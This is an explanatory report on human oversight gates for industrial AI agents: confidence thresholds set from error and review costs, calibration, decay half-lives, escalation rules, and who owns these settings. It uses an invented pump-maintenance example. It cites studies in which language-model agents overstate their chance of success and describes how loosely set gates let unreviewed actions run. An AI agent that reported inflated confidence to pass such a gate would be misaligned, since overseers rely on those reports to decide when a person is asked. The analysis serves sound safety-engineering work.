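# Human oversight of industrial AI agents: who sets the thresholds and who answers for the escalation rules

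## Industrial AI agents and the settings that decide when a person is asked

An industrial AI agent is software built on an AI model that reads data from a factory, refinery, power plant or utility and proposes or carries out actions there, such as issuing a repair order, changing the maintenance schedule or setting a new target value for a machine. Only some of these actions are safe to run unchecked, so companies put a check, or gate, between the agent and the plant. The gate determines whether a proposed action runs, waits, is blocked or goes to a person.

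People configure the gate in advance. A threshold is the value at which the gate's decision changes, for example a minimum confidence or a maximum cost. A decay parameter sets how fast a reading, a stored fact or the agent's earned trust loses weight over time. An escalation rule sets out which cases go to a person, which person, with what information and by when, and what happens if nobody replies.

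Whoever sets these values decides in advance when a person will have a say in what the agent does. Plants have long experience with such settings, because someone had to choose every alarm and shutdown limit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists unauthorised changes to alarm thresholds among the incidents that can damage equipment or endanger life. The people who set the values for an AI agent may work for a software supplier or an IT department and may never have been in the control room.

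### The layers of plant control

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment and software that monitor or move physical things, as opposed to information technology (IT). Its basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank. A controller uses the measurement and a target value, called the set point, to calculate a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, then carries it out. According to NIST, each cycle of a loop takes between milliseconds and minutes, and timing is one reason to automate these loops, since people may be unable to keep up reliably. Operators and engineers adjust set points and other parameters from a screen and watch the results, but nobody approves the individual corrections.

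Loops are arranged in layers, and the Purdue model is a widely accepted way to describe them. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the Purdue model to show which layers typically contain AI.

| Level | What is there | Typical AI use, after CISA |
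|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, which run one machine, cell or line | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory and distributed control systems, operators' screens | Models that warn operators of early signs of trouble |
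| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems; historians, which store past readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Systems for corporate processes and decisions | Agents and language models that support workflows and analyse plant data |

Predictive models, which learn from past data to forecast failures or quality problems, therefore mostly work close to the machinery. Large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and the agents built on them mostly work at the top, sometimes on data that the plant has exported from its control network. That distance gives the machinery only limited protection, because an agent can still affect it through the technicians' job list. If an agent postpones an inspection, it sends no command to any controller, but a pump can then run for weeks on a bearing that nobody has checked.

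Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, which is often independent of the ordinary controls. NIST describes it as sensors, logic and final elements such as valves that bring the process to a safe state "when predetermined thresholds are violated". It is typically used in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants. Where the two systems are separate, a failure of the ordinary controls does not disable the protection, although some newer designs let them communicate.

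A shutdown limit and an agent's threshold are both numbers in a configuration, but the limit applies to a measured quantity, such as pressure or temperature, while the threshold often applies to the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The same pressure or temperature reading is meant to give the same result every time, whereas developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. Language models can also invent plausible facts. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial environments.

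### What agents do in plants in late 2026

Industrial AI agents mostly watch, advise and prepare work for people. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, place most industrial deployments in the earliest phase of a slow progression. Both work for ACS, which engineers and integrates control systems, and they give their own opinion. In their typical case, an agent notices that a machine's failures follow its operating cycles rather than the calendar, and recommends changing the service interval to match. An operator looks at the evidence and decides whether to make the change.

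*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial applications often rely on predefined workflows and remain limited in core tasks such as process control. The trade outlet TechTarget describes agents' current work as coordination: which job needs attention, which technician should go, which part is required, and when a person has to review a recommendation.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, announced on 9 November 2026 that AI-based process models were in live use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before they adjust anything. In one distillation process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. This is a before-and-after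 comparison, so other changes at the plant may explain part of the drop. Automated transfer of the results to the control system is still in development.

Honeywell's control-room assistant, which uses language models, also only advises operators. In pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, it warned them of trouble an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the ordinary alarm, according to Honeywell figures reported in Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* gives an average of 12 minutes over five forecast events at the TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Five events is a small sample, and counting only correct forecasts leaves out warnings that were not followed by trouble.

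Suppliers' announcements describe somewhat more autonomy than plants now give their agents. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said on 21 October 2026 that they would develop agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while plant personnel keep control of critical decisions, Chemical Processing reported. *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), a company release of 1 December carried by Processing Magazine, describes an agent that carries out tasks at a user's direction in simulation and refinery-planning software, not on plant equipment. Yggdrasil, a group of North Sea platforms with production planned from 2027, aims to run largely without people on board. Even for this project, a vice president of the supplier Siemens Energy writes in POWER that operators must keep final authority and that full autonomy is a long-term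 vision.

Some documented AI systems, however, control a process without a person approving each move. The best-described case is a distillation tower at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the tower's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS Materials and the supplier Yokogawa used a simulator built from plant data to train a controller by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards for its actions.

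Operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing the ones they accepted into the control system by hand, before the AI acted directly. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa and ENEOS announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year (Yokogawa, 2023), and by 2026 it had run for more than four years. An ENEOS manager says the AI uses about 40% less steam than manual control in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which is Yokogawa-sponsored coverage of a Yokogawa conference.

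The second case involves the same supplier and algorithm. Yokogawa (2025) says several of its agents "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reports that the plant used 10 to 15% less amine (the chemical that absorbs the gas) and steam, but these were initial results from an evaluation that was still under way.

Both accounts come from parties with an interest in the outcome, though four years of routine production suggests more than a demonstration. Neither system is a language-model agent, and each does a bounded job. At ENEOS, rule-based limits restrict what the AI may do, the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active, and operators can switch the AI off. One adjustment every 15 minutes comes to 96 a day. Once ENEOS stopped asking operators about each one, the human decision was made in advance by whoever set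 the limits.

AI use may also extend beyond official deployments. Krans and Idzikowski write that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often with no clear rules for how those tools interact with critical systems.

### One proposed action and its gate

The example used from here on is invented, as are all its numbers. A chemical plant uses an agent to look after the bearings of its pumps. The agent reads vibration and temperature from the historian, past repairs from the maintenance system and stock levels from the purchasing system. It can order parts and schedule or defer inspections, but it cannot start or stop a pump. A separate safety instrumented system stops any pump whose bearing temperature passes a fixed limit, regardless of what the agent concludes. Ren and colleagues describe maintenance agents with similar links to maintenance-management and spare-parts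 systems. On their five-level scale, which runs from tool assistance to self-evolution, this agent would be at about the second level, where an agent completes well-defined tasks within set boundaries.

On a Tuesday, the agent proposes postponing Friday's inspection of pump 14 until a planned shutdown five weeks later. Vibration has risen gradually but is still in the normal range. Sixty days ago, a technician opened the housing and noted that the bearing was in good condition.

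The decay parameter acts first. The plant has given technicians' notes a half-life of 30 days, so this 60-day-old note has a quarter of its original weight. The agent's confidence that the bearing will last until the shutdown is therefore 0.88, instead of the 0.93 it would be with the note at full weight.

The gate next checks confidence. A deferral runs without a person's approval only if its confidence is at least 0.90, so this one does not run. Part orders also have a price threshold, and the gate holds any above €2,000. Whether 0.90 is sensible depends on how much harm a wrong deferral does compared with a needless question, and a simple formula relates the threshold to that comparison.

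The escalation rule then sends the case to the maintenance engineer on the day shift, with the vibration trend, the technician's dated note, and the information that pump 14 has no standby. The engineer has until noon on Thursday to answer. If no answer comes, the case passes to the operations manager, and if the manager doesn't answer either, the inspection goes ahead on Friday as planned.

Changing any one of the three settings could have let the deferral go ahead without the engineer. With a half-life of 90 days, the note would still carry about 63% of its weight, the confidence would be just above 0.90, and the agent would defer the work without asking anyone, even though the bearing and its vibration were the same. A threshold of 0.85 would have the same effect. If the escalation rule treated silence as consent, the gate would still escalate the case, but the deferral would go through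 whenever both people were busy.

The gate can make two kinds of error. If it sends the deferral to the engineer and the bearing would have lasted, that is a false escalation, because the plant asked a person about an action that was right. If it lets the deferral through and the bearing seizes in the third week, that is a missed escalation, because a wrong action ran without anyone being asked. The safety instrumented system may still stop the pump in time to prevent a fire, but the plant loses the bearing and some production. Official guidance does not always cover both errors. In a fictional case about maintaining a generator, CISA names premature replacement as the risk of a poor prediction but does not mention failures that the prediction misses.

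### Choosing, approving and answering

At least seven parties could put a value into the pump agent's configuration, and each knows something that the others do not.

| Party | What it knows best | A value it might set |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the agent behaves across many customers | The default confidence threshold |
| Integrator | How the agent connects to this plant's systems | The half-life of technicians' notes |
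| IT department | Accounts, networks, message routes | The channel that carries an escalation |
| Operations manager | Production targets, cost of downtime, staffing | The €2,000 limit on part orders, the time to reply |
| Process engineer | What the process does when a pump fails | A stricter threshold for pumps with no standby |
| Safety engineer | Hazards and protective systems | A list of pumps whose inspections the agent may never defer |
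| Control-room operator | How the pump behaves now, and what else needs attention on the shift | A temporary hold on the agent's actions |

The table shows who could set a value, not who should. It covers only that choice. A second person may have to approve the value before it takes effect, and a third may have to answer for its consequences.

Suppose the supplier shipped the 90-day half-life as a default and the integrator left it alone. The operations manager signed acceptance papers that covered the whole system but did not mention the half-life. Then the bearing seizes. The supplier chose the value, and in a sense so did the integrator, because leaving a default in place is a choice even if nobody remembers making it. The manager approved the value without seeing it. Who answers for the damage depends on contracts, the law and the company's own rules, and the blame may well fall first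 on the maintenance engineer, whom the system never asked.

Plants already divide these roles in cybersecurity. NIST recommends a team that includes IT staff, a control engineer, a control system operator and a manager, and that consults the control-system vendor or integrator. Senior executives, however, hold complete responsibility and accountability, including for safety incidents and equipment damage that a cyber incident causes. This arrangement does not cover a badly chosen half-life, because that is not a cyber incident.

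People who write about industrial agents tend to ask simply who owns these settings. Krans and Idzikowski ask who owns the boundary between an agent's recommendation and autonomous action, and TechTarget advises buyers to ask who owns the rules an agent follows. "Owns" can mean that a person can edit a setting, puts it into force by signing it, or bears the consequences if it is wrong. In the pump example, the integrator, the operations manager and the maintenance engineer could each be the owner in one of these senses, but none would be the owner in all three.

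## How a threshold decides between acting and asking

The pump agent's 0.90 threshold for deferrals can be checked against what a wrong deferral costs the plant and what it costs to have an engineer review the case first.

### The cost rule

Call the cost of a wrong automatic action C_e and the cost of a review C_r, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. A proposed action has some probability p of being wrong. If the gate lets it run, the expected cost is p × C_e. If the gate sends it to a person, the plant pays C_r whatever the answer, and a wrong action never runs. Asking is cheaper when p × C_e is greater than C_r, which is the same as

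p > C_r / C_e

Agents usually report confidence, not probability of error, so in practice the rule is to act alone only when confidence is above 1 − C_r/C_e, where C_r is the cost of a review and C_e the cost of an error. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost, provided that the confidence figures are accurate and a review costs less than an error. The idea of abstaining when confidence is low goes back to Chow's rule of 1970.

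Suppose a wrongly deferred inspection costs the pump plant €50,000, mostly in lost production, and a review costs €100. Then C_r/C_e is 0.002, and the agent needs confidence above 99.8% to defer without asking. A wrong parts order costs only €500 in return shipping and restocking, so the ratio is 0.2 and the agent can order without asking if its confidence is above 80%.

At these costs, the plant's confidence threshold was much too low. At a confidence of 0.88, allowing the deferral for pump 14 without review had an expected cost of 0.12 × €50,000, or €6,000, while a review cost €100. Giving the technician's note full weight would have raised the confidence to 0.93, but the expected cost would still have been €3,500, so the case should have gone to the engineer at either confidence level.

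Every threshold implies a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review, even if nobody calculated it. A threshold of 90% is right if an error costs 10 times as much as a review, 99% if it costs 100 times as much, and 99.8% if it costs 500 times as much. Whoever estimates the costs therefore in effect sets the threshold, even if someone else enters it. If the operations manager counts only the new bearing and the fitter's time, say €5,000, the threshold for deferrals is 98%. If the maintenance engineer adds the lost production, it is 99.8%.

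The cost of a review, C_r, is just as debatable. It includes the engineer's quarter of an hour and, if a machine stands idle until the answer comes, the lost output. At €1,000 per review, the threshold for deferrals drops from 99.8% back to 98%. People who know the plant have to make these estimates, which can be wrong. Asking is also worth less than the rule assumes if the reviewer sometimes approves wrong actions.

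### What the agent's confidence is worth

The rule depends on the real probability of error, but the gate has only the agent's stated confidence. That confidence is accurate if the agent is calibrated, meaning that about 998 in 1,000 of the actions it rates at 99.8% prove right. Suppose instead that the agent is right only 97% of the time when it states 99.9%. The gate lets the deferral run, and the plant takes on an expected loss of €1,500 to save the €100 cost of a review. Checking the configuration would not reveal the problem, because the threshold itself is correct.

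The gaps measured in language-model agents are far larger. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had three models attempt 100 software tasks that require changes across several files, then asked the same models how likely it was that the attempts had succeeded.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
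| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average. The stated confidences of successful and failed attempts also overlapped almost completely, which is a separate problem from overconfidence. A plant can correct figures that are all 20 points too high by subtracting 20 points, but no correction or threshold can separate right actions from wrong ones if both get the same figures.

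The accuracy of an agent's reported confidence also depends on when it is measured. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, while 31% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. A gate that reads confidence when the agent starts planning, rather than just before it acts, therefore uses the less accurate of two poor estimates. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that several models grew more overconfident over the course of multi-step tasks. Several also learned to reduce their overconfidence, but none eliminated it.

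A plant that accepts a supplier's model upgrade should recheck its thresholds, because a better model is not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though two models beat the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

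*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. With a single threshold, this pattern leads to unnecessary escalations on routine work and missed escalations on difficult cases, where a person would have been most useful.

These figures come from coding tasks and test questions, so they don't measure how far off a maintenance agent's stated confidence about a pump bearing would be. They are still a good reason to check a stated confidence before using it in the cost formula.

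A plant can correct the confidence figures against its own records. In temperature scaling, a common method, engineers use past cases with known outcomes to fit one number that stretches or shrinks all the confidences. In Brom's tests on one poorly calibrated model, this lowered the average cost per case from 0.99 to 0.79 reviews when an error cost as much as ten reviews, and from 3.04 to 1.28 when an error cost as much as a hundred. Engineers should calibrate before they set the threshold from the costs, because adjusting the calibration until the costs look good distorts the probability that the formula needs.

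High thresholds also require a lot of evidence. Brom gives a formula for the smallest number of checked cases, all of them right, that can support a claimed accuracy with 95% credibility. The formula gives 58 cases for an accuracy of 95%, 298 for 99%, and 1,496 for the 99.8% that the deferral needs. A plant that defers 20 inspections a week would need almost a year and a half of deferrals without one mistake, and it would learn the outcome of each only weeks later.

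### Rare errors and many questions

Even a good detector of wrong actions produces mostly false escalations when wrong actions are rare. Suppose agents across a large site propose 10,000 actions a month, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. It flags 90 wrong actions and 495 right ones, so people receive 585 escalations, and only about 15% of them involve a wrong action. The other 10 wrong actions run without anyone being asked.

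The prices again determine whether that is a good arrangement. Here is the monthly bill if every action were a deferral, and the bill if every action were a parts order.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrong actions that run | Cost if deferrals | Cost if parts orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything runs | 0 | 100 | €5,000,000 | €50,000 |
| Flagged actions go to a person | 585 | 10 | €558,500 | €63,500 |
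| Everything goes to a person | 10,000 | 0 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

The detector is clearly worth having for deferrals, but for parts orders the plant would do better to switch it off and pay for the mistakes. The cost rule leads to the same conclusions, because a flagged action has a 15% chance of being wrong, which is far above the 0.2% threshold for asking about a deferral but below the 20% threshold for asking about a parts order.

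Brom's measure for this comparison is reviews per avoided error, the number of extra reviews a stricter gate causes divided by the number of wrong actions it prevents. Here that is 585 divided by 90, or 6.5, so the detector is worth using if an error is worse than 6.5 extra reviews. That holds for a wrong deferral, which is as bad as 500 reviews, but not for a wrong parts order, which is as bad as 5. Reviewing everything would take another 9,415 reviews to catch the last 10 errors, over 900 each, which is too many even for deferrals. A maintenance engineer can answer "would you look at seven of these to stop one?" without knowing any statistics, which makes the measure convenient.

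### An audit of gates that promise an accuracy

A company can require at least 95% of the actions the agent takes alone to be right, instead of pricing errors. Brom audited selective gates of this kind, which work like the pump agent's confidence check but apply to a model's answers. The models were Laya, whose weights are public, and Jev, which is available only through its vendor's interface. Both receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. The main task was to work out what a person wants from a short command to a voice assistant.

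The obvious way to choose the threshold is unreliable. It takes a sample of cases with known answers and picks the lowest value at which the accepted answers meet the target. Brom tried this in 190 combinations of model, data and target, drawing thousands of samples for each. In 147 of them, the chosen threshold missed its target in clearly more than 5% of draws, the limit set for the audit. The method picks the first threshold that meets the target on the sample, and a threshold that only just meets it there has roughly an even chance of falling short on other cases.

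A stricter method, Learn then Test, starts at the highest threshold and works down, accepting each lower threshold only if a statistical test rules out, at a set confidence level, that the true accuracy is below target. The accuracy guarantee held in all 190 combinations, but the method allowed fewer automatic decisions, an average of 478 per 1,000 instead of 659 for Jev, and 89 instead of 277 for Laya without extra training. It still failed in two of six checks on fresh data from the same collection, so its guarantee holds only for cases that closely resemble the sample.

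As the gate became stricter, each extra review prevented fewer errors. Sending the least confident 10% of the Portuguese commands to a person removed 32 of Jev's 53 errors, at about 3 reviews per avoided error. The next 10% took about 6 reviews per avoided error, and beyond that almost no errors were left to avoid. Jev was also wrong on 4 of the 728 answers to which it gave a probability of 1.00 (rounded to two decimals). Its accuracy on those answers, 99.45%, is below the 99.8% that the pump plant needs for a deferral, although with so few errors the true figure could be slightly above 99.8%.

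A threshold can also stop working when the inputs change. Brom calibrated one on clean text so that at least 95% of accepted answers would be correct. With typing errors added, Jev missed that target in 9 of 12 test conditions, even though its overall accuracy fell by only about 1 or 2 percentage points. Calibrated on English commands, Jev met the target in 8 of 51 other languages. Its accepted answers in English were 96.2% correct, so a drop of more than 1.2 points in another language was enough to miss it. Technicians type their notes in a hurry and in whatever language the shift speaks, so a plant that calibrates its threshold on tidied-up records risks the same failure.

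Brom also changed the task partway through long streams of cases. When the model and threshold stayed the same, about 95% of the later blocks of 500 cases fell below the promised accuracy. Choosing the threshold again for every block reduced that to 37% under one kind of change and 21% under another, but required people to label between 300 and 570 of every 1,000 cases.

The audit is one author's preprint about short texts, and Brom labels much of it, including the 147 of 190 figure, as exploratory. Its statistical points should carry over to plants, though the exact rates probably won't, because the points concern small samples and changing inputs rather than voice assistants. Plants may well have the harder problem, since deferrals and parts orders need separate thresholds and therefore separate records. When Brom set a separate threshold for each of 59 types of command, with about 17 sample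 cases each, the simple method missed a 99% target in 34% to 85% of trials, and a more careful one let no answers through.

Statistics cannot settle how strict the gate should be. "Which error is worse is not a statistical question", Brom writes, and the answer must be fixed with whoever is accountable for the process. Brom is referring to missed and false escalations, not to the promised accuracy, but the accuracy worth promising depends on how those errors are weighed, so the same person has to be involved in both decisions. Otherwise the weighing is left to a technical default such as F1, a standard score for classifiers that treats the two errors almost alike. Out of 1,000 answers, the threshold that maximised F1 let through 39 of Jev's wrong ones and sent 14 right ones to a person. That is reasonable if the two errors are about equally serious, but nobody had said that they were.

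### One score or several conditions

Besides a confidence figure, a gate could check how complete the sensor data are and whether the agent has encountered similar cases. The configuration can combine all of these into one score or set a separate condition that each must meet.

In a blended score, high values can hide a low one. Suppose the pump agent is 0.98 confident and its data are 0.97 complete, but the pump's similarity to past cases is only 0.35 because it is a new model. The average is 0.77, which passes a combined threshold of 0.75. A separate minimum of 0.60 for similarity would rightly stop the deferral, because the agent's confidence means little for a pump unlike any it has data on.

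Chang (2026), in *TRW*, publishes a complete policy of separate conditions. It belongs to TRACE-RealWorld, a system that decides whether a forecast is good enough to act on, and Chang tested it on simulated flood-rescue missions over real geography. To clear a dispatch, the gate checks these conditions:

| Condition | Required value |
|---|---|
| Support: how well the model covers this kind of situation | At least 0.60 |
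| Distance from the situations the model knows | At most 0.35 |
| Calibrated uncertainty | At most 0.30 |
| How far ahead the forecast reaches | At most 8 steps |
| Age of the observation behind an irreversible action | At most 1,800 seconds |
| Unanswered objections to the forecast | None |
| Human authority to send a rescue boat or ground team | Present |

The forecast must also stay valid for as long as the action lasts. The gate has five possible outcomes: block, escalate, allow with qualifications, hold, and clear. If several apply, the one listed first takes effect. A reversible step, such as sending something to look, can go ahead with qualifications without the commander's authority.

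Separate conditions are more useful than a combined score to the person who receives a case. An engineer who reads "no data on this pump model" knows what to check, which "combined score 0.71" would not show. Sometimes the system can get the missing data itself. In Chang's demonstration, a dispatch failed on support, the system named the missing observation and held the boat, a drone supplied the observation, and the gate cleared an alternative. Whether to make such a check again depends on cost. An observation is worth getting only if it is likely enough to change the decision and to save more than it costs. For pump 14, a technician with a handheld vibration meter might resolve the question for less than a review would cost.

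Each separate condition adds a number that somebody has to choose and defend, and Chang sets these values without deriving them from the consequences of errors. The experiments compare ways of refreshing data and repairing plans, so they do not show that separate conditions work better than one good score. Adding conditions also increases false alarms. If each of five independent conditions wrongly stops 5% of correct actions, together they stop about 23%.

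A strict threshold can send every decision to a fallback. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted simple rules of the form "in this situation, take this action" from the logs of trained reinforcement-learning agents. A rule's confidence was the share of times the agent had taken that action in that situation. When Liu admitted only rules with a confidence of at least 0.90, so few qualified that the combined system sent 100% of its held-out decisions to the fallback. With the threshold at 0.70, the rules covered 98.3% of decisions in one task and 95.7% in the other.

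These were toy control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Liu tried only two settings, and the fallback was another automatic policy, not a person. In a plant, the fallback would be an engineer who has to approve everything, which the company bought the agent to avoid. The lower threshold did not guarantee good performance. On the pole-balancing task, the combined system scored 206 points, while four of the eight original agents reached the maximum of 500. Liu's confidence measured how consistently an agent had behaved, not how often it was right, so a threshold of 0.90 can't be interpreted without knowing what it measures.

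Lowering the threshold also doesn't help if the data are insufficient to answer the question. When models rated a set of political claims on a six-level truth scale, Brom found no threshold at which the accepted answers reached even 90% accuracy. Getting more information can help in such a case, and so can asking a less precise question. Vibration readings that cannot show whether a bearing will last five weeks may still show whether it will last one.

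### Harm that the prices leave out

The cost rule can include a price for an injury. If that price is €5 million and a review still costs €100, the agent may act alone only when the chance of causing the injury is below 1 in 50,000. By Brom's formula, the plant would need roughly 150,000 checked actions without an error to support a claim that the risk is that low. No pump agent will build up that record, so even a manager who accepts the price cannot know whether the gate keeps the risk below the limit. The price is also objectionable in itself, because it commits the plant in advance to accepting a certain rate of injuries in exchange for fewer reviews, and the people who would be injured usually had no part in the calculation.

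A prohibition suits these cases better than a very high threshold. For example, the safety engineer keeps a list of pumps whose inspections the agent may never defer, however confident it is. Similarly, the safety instrumented system stops the pump at a fixed temperature without weighing the cost of the stop. The cost rule can decide among the actions that are not prohibited.

Irreversible harm is also hard to capture in C_e, because C_e is a single figure and the cost of a wrong action often depends on how soon somebody notices it. Wrongly deferring an inspection costs almost nothing if the planner reschedules it on the first day, but €50,000 once the bearing has seized. Chang proves that later repair cannot remove violations caused by irreversible actions, and therefore ties the evidence an action needs to its reversibility as well as its possible loss. An estimate of C_e is too low if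 it assumes that every reversible mistake will be reversed. In the simulated missions, the system detected only 83% to 89% of the cases that needed repair, and 10 of the 97 repairs it started were incomplete when the mission ended.

The formula also leaves out who pays each cost. Suppose the pump agent is 98.5% confident in a deferral. For the plant as a whole, the expected loss is 1.5% of €50,000, or €750, so a €100 review is well worth it. But only €5,000 of the €50,000, for the bearing and the labour, comes out of the maintenance budget. The rest appears as missed production in another department's accounts. For the maintenance budget, the expected loss is €75, so the review looks like a waste of money. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between them can be wider if the loss falls on a contractor's crew or on neighbours, or if a supplier chose the threshold and pays for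 neither the reviews nor the bearings. Whoever approves a threshold therefore needs to see whose losses went into C_e, as well as the total.

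## How decay parameters reduce the weight of old data and past performance

A gate compares a confidence value with its threshold. That value depends partly on old information, such as the technician's note on pump 14, so the half-life of that information can affect the outcome as much as the threshold does.

Plants can apply the same idea to the agent itself and let its recent record determine how much it may do alone. This needs different settings, because a stored fact becomes less reliable with age and loses weight until somebody checks it again. An agent's authority can go up as well as down, and sometimes its old mistakes lose weight.

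### A half-life is also an inspection interval

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes software that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and stores the facts it learns. Each fact has a confidence, which the system reduces with age:

c_t = c_0 × 2^(−t/h)

Here c_0 is the confidence when the agent stored the fact, t is the fact's age, and h is the half-life, 30 days by default. The system does this calculation each time the agent reads a fact, and it doesn't change the stored record. Changing the half-life therefore changes the weight of every stored fact at once, even without a new inspection of the machine.

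Suppose a technician opens the housing of pump 14 and finds the bearing in good condition, and the agent stores that assessment with a confidence of 0.95. The plant requires at least 0.80 before the agent may rely on a stored assessment. The assessment drops below 0.80 after 7.4 days with a 30-day half-life and after 22.3 days with a 90-day half-life. The general formula is h × log₂(c_0/θ), where h is the half-life, c_0 is the initial confidence and θ is the minimum. To keep the agent working without asking questions, somebody has to inspect the bearing about once a week with the shorter half-life and every three weeks with the longer one. Maintenance planners normally set such an interval from failure records and running hours. An integrator can triple it by editing a memory setting, which is a reason to require the same approval for that edit as for a change to the inspection schedule.

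The interval is also sensitive to the stored value and the minimum. Raising the minimum from 0.80 to 0.90 shortens it to only 2.3 days with the same 30-day half-life. If the minimum were 99.8%, the threshold the cost rule gave for deferrals, an assessment stored at 99.9% would expire in about an hour. Plants don't inspect their bearings every hour, so a half-life of a few weeks doesn't work with the high thresholds that costly errors require.

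A confidence reduced in this way is usually no longer a probability. If it were, a 30-day half-life would mean that half of all good bearings go bad within a month, a failure rate few plants would accept. If failure records show that half of the good bearings are still good after four years, the half-life should be four years, and the assessment takes about a year to fall from 0.95 to 0.80. A figure reduced at that rate could reasonably go into the cost formula. Even then, an assessment stored at 99.9% would fall below 99.8% in about two days, so an old assessment cannot justify a five-week deferral without current vibration data.

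A 30-day half-life is better understood as a way to make someone look again. A plain age limit, like the one in Chang's rescue policy, does this more openly.

Brady's deployment does not show that 30 days is a good value, even for the system's purposes. The deployment lasted 23 days, so a fact from the first day still had 59% of its confidence at the end. It had one operator, and the agent worked through email and a web interface, not with machinery. Brady presents the deployment as an illustration of what the design allows.

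### The shape of the curve and the start of the clock

With a half-life, a fact loses the same share of its remaining weight every day. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, use a more flexible curve, the Weibull function, which they take from earlier work on agent memory:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

The weight w starts at 1. The scale η determines how quickly it falls overall, and the shape κ determines when most of the fall happens. With κ = 1, the weight follows the ordinary half-life curve. With κ below 1, it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With κ above 1, it stays high for a while and then falls quickly. The three curves below all reach 50% after 30 days.

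| Shape κ | Weight after 7 days | After 30 days | After 60 days | Time for 0.95 to fall to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 50% | 38% | 1.8 days |
| 1 | 85% | 50% | 25% | 7.4 days |
| 2 | 96% | 50% | 6% | 14.9 days |

A supplier could truthfully describe any of these settings as a half-life of 30 days, even though one triggers a new inspection after two days, another after one week and the third after two weeks. The right shape depends on how the part fails. Maintenance engineers have long used the same function to model the share of parts that survive to a given age, with κ above 1 for parts that wear out and below 1 for parts that tend to fail soon after installation. A plant with good failure records can therefore estimate κ for its own bearings, but an integrator who has never seen those records would have to guess.

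Lam and colleagues measure an item's age from when the agent last retrieved it successfully, not from when somebody made the observation. This is reasonable for an assistant that remembers a user's preferences, because a memory that it keeps using is probably still relevant. In a plant it would be dangerous, and the age of an inspection has to be measured from the date of the inspection. If age is measured from the last retrieval and the pump agent reads the technician's note every morning, the note is never treated as more than a day old, and its weight hardly falls while the bearing wears.

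The framework from Lam and colleagues also filters out any item whose weight is below a single freshness threshold before the agent sees it. A plant would at least need different scales for different kinds of fact, since a vibration reading can be out of date in an hour while a part number may stay correct for ten years. The framework is a theoretical design, and Lam and colleagues leave experiments to later work.

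### Age and events

Any time-based decay handles the part number badly, because the number loses weight every day while it is still correct, then becomes wrong as soon as a technician fits a different bearing. The note about the old bearing's condition also stops applying then, but if the technician wrote it the day before with a confidence of 0.95, the formula still gives it 0.93.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, proposes a check that responds to events instead. It is meant for coding agents, which rely on written records of what a software project has decided and how its systems are set up. Each paragraph, list item or table row in those records can name its sources, and the software keeps a digital fingerprint of every source from the last review. At the start of each session, a script compares the fingerprints and flags every statement with a source that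 has changed. The result is the Context Decay Index (CDI):

CDI = statements with a changed source / statements that name a source

In the pump plant, the note on a bearing's condition could name the work order for its installation, the grease specification and the pump's speed setting. A new work order, a different grease or a higher speed would flag the note the next time the agent started work. Suppose 300 of the agent's 400 stored statements name a source, and the source has changed for 45 of those 300. The index is then 15%. The other 100 statements don't enter the calculation, so the index can be low even when many facts can't be checked this way. When no statement names a source, Gholinejad's script reports the index as undefined, not as zero.

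The index counts statements that need checking, including some that may still be true. The note about the bearing, for example, may still be correct after the grease specification changes. During a planned shutdown, when technicians replace hundreds of parts in a week, the agent could flag most of its stored statements about the site, and someone would have to check them.

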